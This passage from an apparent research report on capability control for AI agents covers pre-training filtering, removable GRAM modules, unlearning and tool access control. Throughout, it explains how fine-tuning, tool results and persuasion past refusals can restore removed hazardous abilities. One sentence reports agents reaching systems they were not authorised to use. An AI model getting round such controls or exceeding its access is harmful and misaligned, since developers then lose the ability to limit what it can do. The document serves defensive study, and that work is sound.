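A model that fails a test of toxicity prediction may still have much of that ability. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish suppressing a capability, which only stops the model from showing it, from removing it. Current benchmarks often can't show which has happened, and a new prompt or fine-tuning may restore a suppressed capability.

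The best reply to this objection is to keep the relevant text out of pre-training. Limited Memory Language Models do this for individual facts by masking them from the loss. O'Brien and colleagues did it for a whole subject, training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of biology keywords, which removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main training stage. A more selective version, used in the final stage, passed the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those it labeled harmless.

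The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about biology related to biological weapons, with no observed loss on unrelated subjects. They also resisted fine-tuning on text about that biology for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as models protected by existing methods applied after pre-training withstood. One of those methods, circuit breaking, trains a model so that harmful text no longer produces its usual internal activity. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing about the removed subject.

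An attack with 300 million tokens is still small, equal to less than 0.1 percent of the text used to train these models. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run many more. They expect good training data to be the bigger obstacle, because the dataset they used for the attack, along with related datasets and tests, cost its makers over $200,000.

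For a hazardous tool, this makes the agent's logs valuable to an attacker. The logs pair compounds with the program's predictions, and training on those pairs could teach a filtered model the missing ability. The developer should therefore guard the logs as carefully as the program.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents that another model had rewritten to include false information about the removed subject. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. They suspect that text resembling biology writing helped the models guess answers. This result is a reason to doubt that false information can keep a model from gaining a hazardous ability, even though invented values can hide a customer's price.

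The experiments used multiple-choice questions and fairly weak models without instruction training. They also tested knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues cite evidence that filtering works less well against tendencies, such as writing toxic text, which don't require precise facts.

### Removable modules

Filtering produces one model with one set of abilities. A company that wants to offer virology abilities to one group of users and cybersecurity abilities to another would have to train a separate model for each. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) try to get several models with different abilities from one training run. Researchers at AE Studio did the work in collaboration with Anthropic.

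Their method, GRAM, adds small modules to every layer of the network, with one set of modules for each restricted subject. The output of the modified part of a layer is

output = core(input) + m₁ × module₁(input) + m₂ × module₂(input) + …,

where each m is 1 if that subject's module is switched on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology text, both the core and the virology module help predict the next token. The virology module always learns from the result, but the shared weights learn from it only some of the time, about half in the main experiment. Most of the subject-specific learning should then end up in the module. To remove virology from the finished model, the developer deletes that module.

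Roland and colleagues measure performance by a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 means the model predicts text on a subject as well as an ordinary model of the same size did after 60 percent of its training. In a small test on children's stories, the model had a ratio of 0.99 on a topic whose module was switched on. On one topic whose module was off, its ratio was 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model never trained on that topic. Switching off a module doesn't bring the ratio to zero, because general knowledge of language helps the model predict any text.

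They then trained models with 800 million parameters on web text, code and scientific papers, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching modules off worked about as well as filtering, and producing five combinations of abilities this way took a fifth of the training compute. It also withstood fine-tuning much better than an unlearning method applied to a finished model. But the fine-tuning attack used only about half a million tokens, about one six-hundredth as many as O'Brien and colleagues used.

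GRAM's most promising result for agent logs comes from a test in which half the training data had no subject labels. Removed subjects had an average ratio of 0.60 under GRAM and 0.85 under filtering. The filtered models learned the restricted subjects from unlabelled documents. GRAM kept all its modules on for those documents, and much of the learning seems to have gone into the module that already specialized in the subject.

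A developer could give a hazardous tool's output its own module in the same way, and the module might absorb some of the spans that a tagger missed. Roland and colleagues didn't test this on agent logs. They removed labels at random, whereas a tagger tends to miss the same phrasing every time. They list non-random label errors as an open problem.

The largest models had 5 billion parameters. As models grew, those with a subject removed fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on that subject. But Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. A developer who has to keep toxicity prediction below a fixed level of accuracy therefore can't rely on the widening gap, because the model with the subject removed also improves with size and may exceed the limit. Anthropic has not applied the method to its production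 models, and nobody knows how well the separation holds up after instruction training.

### Training on tool use

A clean base model can still acquire the ability later by training on tool use, as Cui and colleagues' models seem to have done to some extent with their image tools. The developer can reduce this risk by masking the program's results from the loss while keeping them visible to the model, or by hiding the compounds from the agent. Neither method is guaranteed to work, and the model could acquire the ability in any new round of training on logs, so the developer has to test each new model without the tool.

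The same applies to the database that O'Brien and colleagues propose for trusted users. The agent's logs from sessions that use the database will contain passages from it. If the company trains its next general model on those logs without precautions, it will put back some of the material it filtered out.

### Who can reach the tool

Access control fails if the model decides who may use the tool, because a user who can talk the model past a refusal can also talk it into a tool call. The solution is to have a program outside the model check the user's account and block unauthorised calls, whatever the model writes. Siddiqui and colleagues regard such controls as a primary line of defence for agents, because some of them can give deterministic guarantees about which actions an agent may take.

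Such a guarantee covers only the paths that the program checks. Access restrictions also fail. In 2026, agents from several laboratories reached systems they were not authorized to use. Giving the agent's environment no password or network route to the toxicity program is safer than leaving the connection in place and forbidding its use.

Authorized users could also get around access restrictions by saving thousands of predictions and training a model on them. Limiting the number of calls would slow this down but not prevent it. But the developer can cancel an account or change a leaked password, whereas no one can recall weights that other people have downloaded.

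### Other sources of the same content

Even if the first three premises are true, the agent may find the same content elsewhere. An agent without access to the customer database can still find Halden Freight's price of 48,250 if it can read the ticket queue, because the escalation in line 5 put the price there.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, measured how much unlearned information agents can get back in this way. They used an existing unlearning method to make a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters forget facts about famous people. They then gave the model web search, Wikipedia and a local database. The score is the average percentage of the correct answer's words that appear, in order, in the model's answer, so lower scores mean less recovery:

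| Setting | Original model | After unlearning | After unlearning and agent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 57.7 | 44.6 | Not reported |
| Agent with tools disabled | 62.2 | 45.8 | 45.1 |
| Agent with tools | 74.6 | 68.6 | 47.5 |

With tools, the unlearned model recovered almost as much as the original. The agent program alone made little difference, so the tools account for most of the rise. In another test, on facts from the Harry Potter books, unlearning reduced a model's score from 37.9 to 9.7, and tools raised it to 29.8.

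The last column shows the effect of a two-stage remedy that starts with ordinary unlearning. In the second stage, the model answers questions with simulated tools, and another language model scores each complete run. For a forgotten fact, a refusal that reveals nothing about it scores 1, looking for the fact without finding it scores −0.5, and stating it in the final answer scores −2. On other questions, correct answers are rewarded and unnecessary refusals are penalized, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything or stop using tools. Reinforcement learning then makes the higher-scoring runs more likely.

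This second stage lowered the score with tools from 68.6 to 47.5 for famous people and from 29.8 to 15.8 for the books. The effect carried over to search tools not used in training, where the score was 46.7. But when Chen and colleagues added an instruction to retrieve information before answering, the score rose from 47.5 to 59.6. The score also depended on which language model graded the runs, and was 60.0 with a different grader. The agent's score on related facts that it was supposed to keep fell slightly, from 60.6 to 55.8.

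The middle row of the table is also mildly reassuring about whether tool use transfers knowledge. During the second stage, the model repeatedly read the forgotten facts in tool results, yet its score without tools hardly changed. But the training also penalized the model for stating those facts, so it may have absorbed some of them and learned not to state them.

The remedy changes whether the agent will look something up and repeat it. The tools still return the facts, and a person who controls the tools can read the results directly. The method is therefore more useful to a company that must not disclose personal details or copyrighted passages through its own model than to one trying to stop a determined user from finding hazardous information. Chen and colleagues suggest adding access control on the tools.

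Pre-training filters have the same gap. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then gave each model the questions with their abstracts. The filtered models did well because they could read the answers in the abstracts. Circuit breaking made models much worse at using the abstracts, so it complemented the filter. But no defence they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

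They reply that an agent adds little danger when it only finds what a person could find with the same search tool. That is convincing for a single fact on a public web page, but less so if the hard part is choosing among hundreds of papers and combining their findings, since an agent might do that much better than its user.

### Which threats each approach meets

| Threat | Ability kept out of the weights | Access to the tool withheld |
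|---|---|---|
| Stolen or openly released weights | Protects, if that copy has no restricted module | Protects the tool, but not anything the weights have absorbed |
| A user who talks the model past a refusal | Leaves the model little to reveal unless it has the tool | Protects, if a program outside the model makes the decision |
| Later fine-tuning | Raises the cost, but enough data can restore the ability | Doesn't prevent it; logs of the tool's results could supply the data |
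| Another tool that returns the same content | Doesn't protect | Doesn't protect until the developer restricts that tool too |

Removable modules keep restricted knowledge from a thief only if the stolen copy lacks them. A company that switches modules on for some users has to store the complete model somewhere, and anyone who steals that model also gets its knowledge of the restricted subjects. For an open release, the company can delete the modules first.

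The case for preventing absorption during training is clearest when someone outside the company controls the weights, because they can run the model without the company's filters or permission checks and connect any tools they like. When the company runs the model itself, it can rely more on access control, because users never have the weights and can't add a tool without permission.

### Combining data, learning and system controls

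Siddiqui and colleagues argue that developers should treat capability control as a separate goal from alignment, meaning training a model to follow human intentions and values. What counts as helpful depends on the context, so users can present a harmful request as an educational one. Capability control is supposed to set limits that hold in any context. They divide it into three layers, and most measures for agent logs fit into one of them:

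| Layer | Examples for an agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Filtered documents, placeholders, invented values, regenerated responses | Has to find nearly everything that teaches the ability |
| Learning | Unlearning, refusal training, Chen and colleagues' agent training | Often suppresses the ability, and later training can bring it back |
| System | Tool permissions, filters on requests and answers, rules based on taint labels | Adds delay, and whoever holds the weights can remove it |

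The layers are worth combining because they fail in different ways. A model whose training data lacked a hazardous recipe might still work it out from harmless chemistry, and a filter on its answers could catch the result. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filter, but the recipe will still be missing from its training data.

If 5 percent of attacks get past each of two controls, 0.25 percent get past both when the failures are independent, and 5 percent do when the same attacks defeat both. Siddiqui and colleagues report no measurements of how independent the layers are. Experiments by O'Brien and colleagues provide some evidence on both sides. Adding circuit breaking to filtering helped against prompts that contained worked examples, but fine-tuning together with a supplied passage defeated the combination.

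Knowledge in a large model may be too interconnected for anyone to remove a hazardous part without damaging the rest. Siddiqui and colleagues accept that perfect removal is difficult, but argue that making the ability harder to recover still stops most realistic attackers, who have limited time and money. This argument is reasonable for the toxicity program, but it doesn't help much with a customer's price, because one successful extraction reveals the whole secret.

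### What each approach costs

Prevention in training can make the agent less capable. For example, Zhang and colleagues' larger agent solved fewer tasks over repeated attempts when they masked terminal output from the loss. Filters also discard harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much text rather than too little, and warn that this may affect a model in ways that standard tests don't show.

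Filtering with the keyword search and classifier used less than 1 percent of the computation that training did, but if a hazardous ability turns up in the finished model, the developer may have to fix the data and train again. Training a separate filtered model for every combination of four restricted subjects would take sixteen runs. GRAM can cover all sixteen combinations with one run, but Roland and colleagues expect building it into a production system to take significant effort.

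Keeping an ability in a tool slows the agent whenever it needs that ability, and permission checks add to the delay. Checking the user's account takes little computation, but Siddiqui and colleagues note that estimating how much each piece of context influenced an answer can take more than generating the answer. Even trusted users lose the ability if the toxicity program is offline or its supplier raises the price.

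The support company also has to update permissions when employees change jobs and check each new tool, which may open another route to the same data. For example, whoever connects the agent to the ticket queue has to notice that escalations contain renewal prices. Such a mistake can happen at any time while the agent is in use, but the company can close the route as soon as it finds it. Changing the permissions won't remove a price that the model has absorbed from its training logs.
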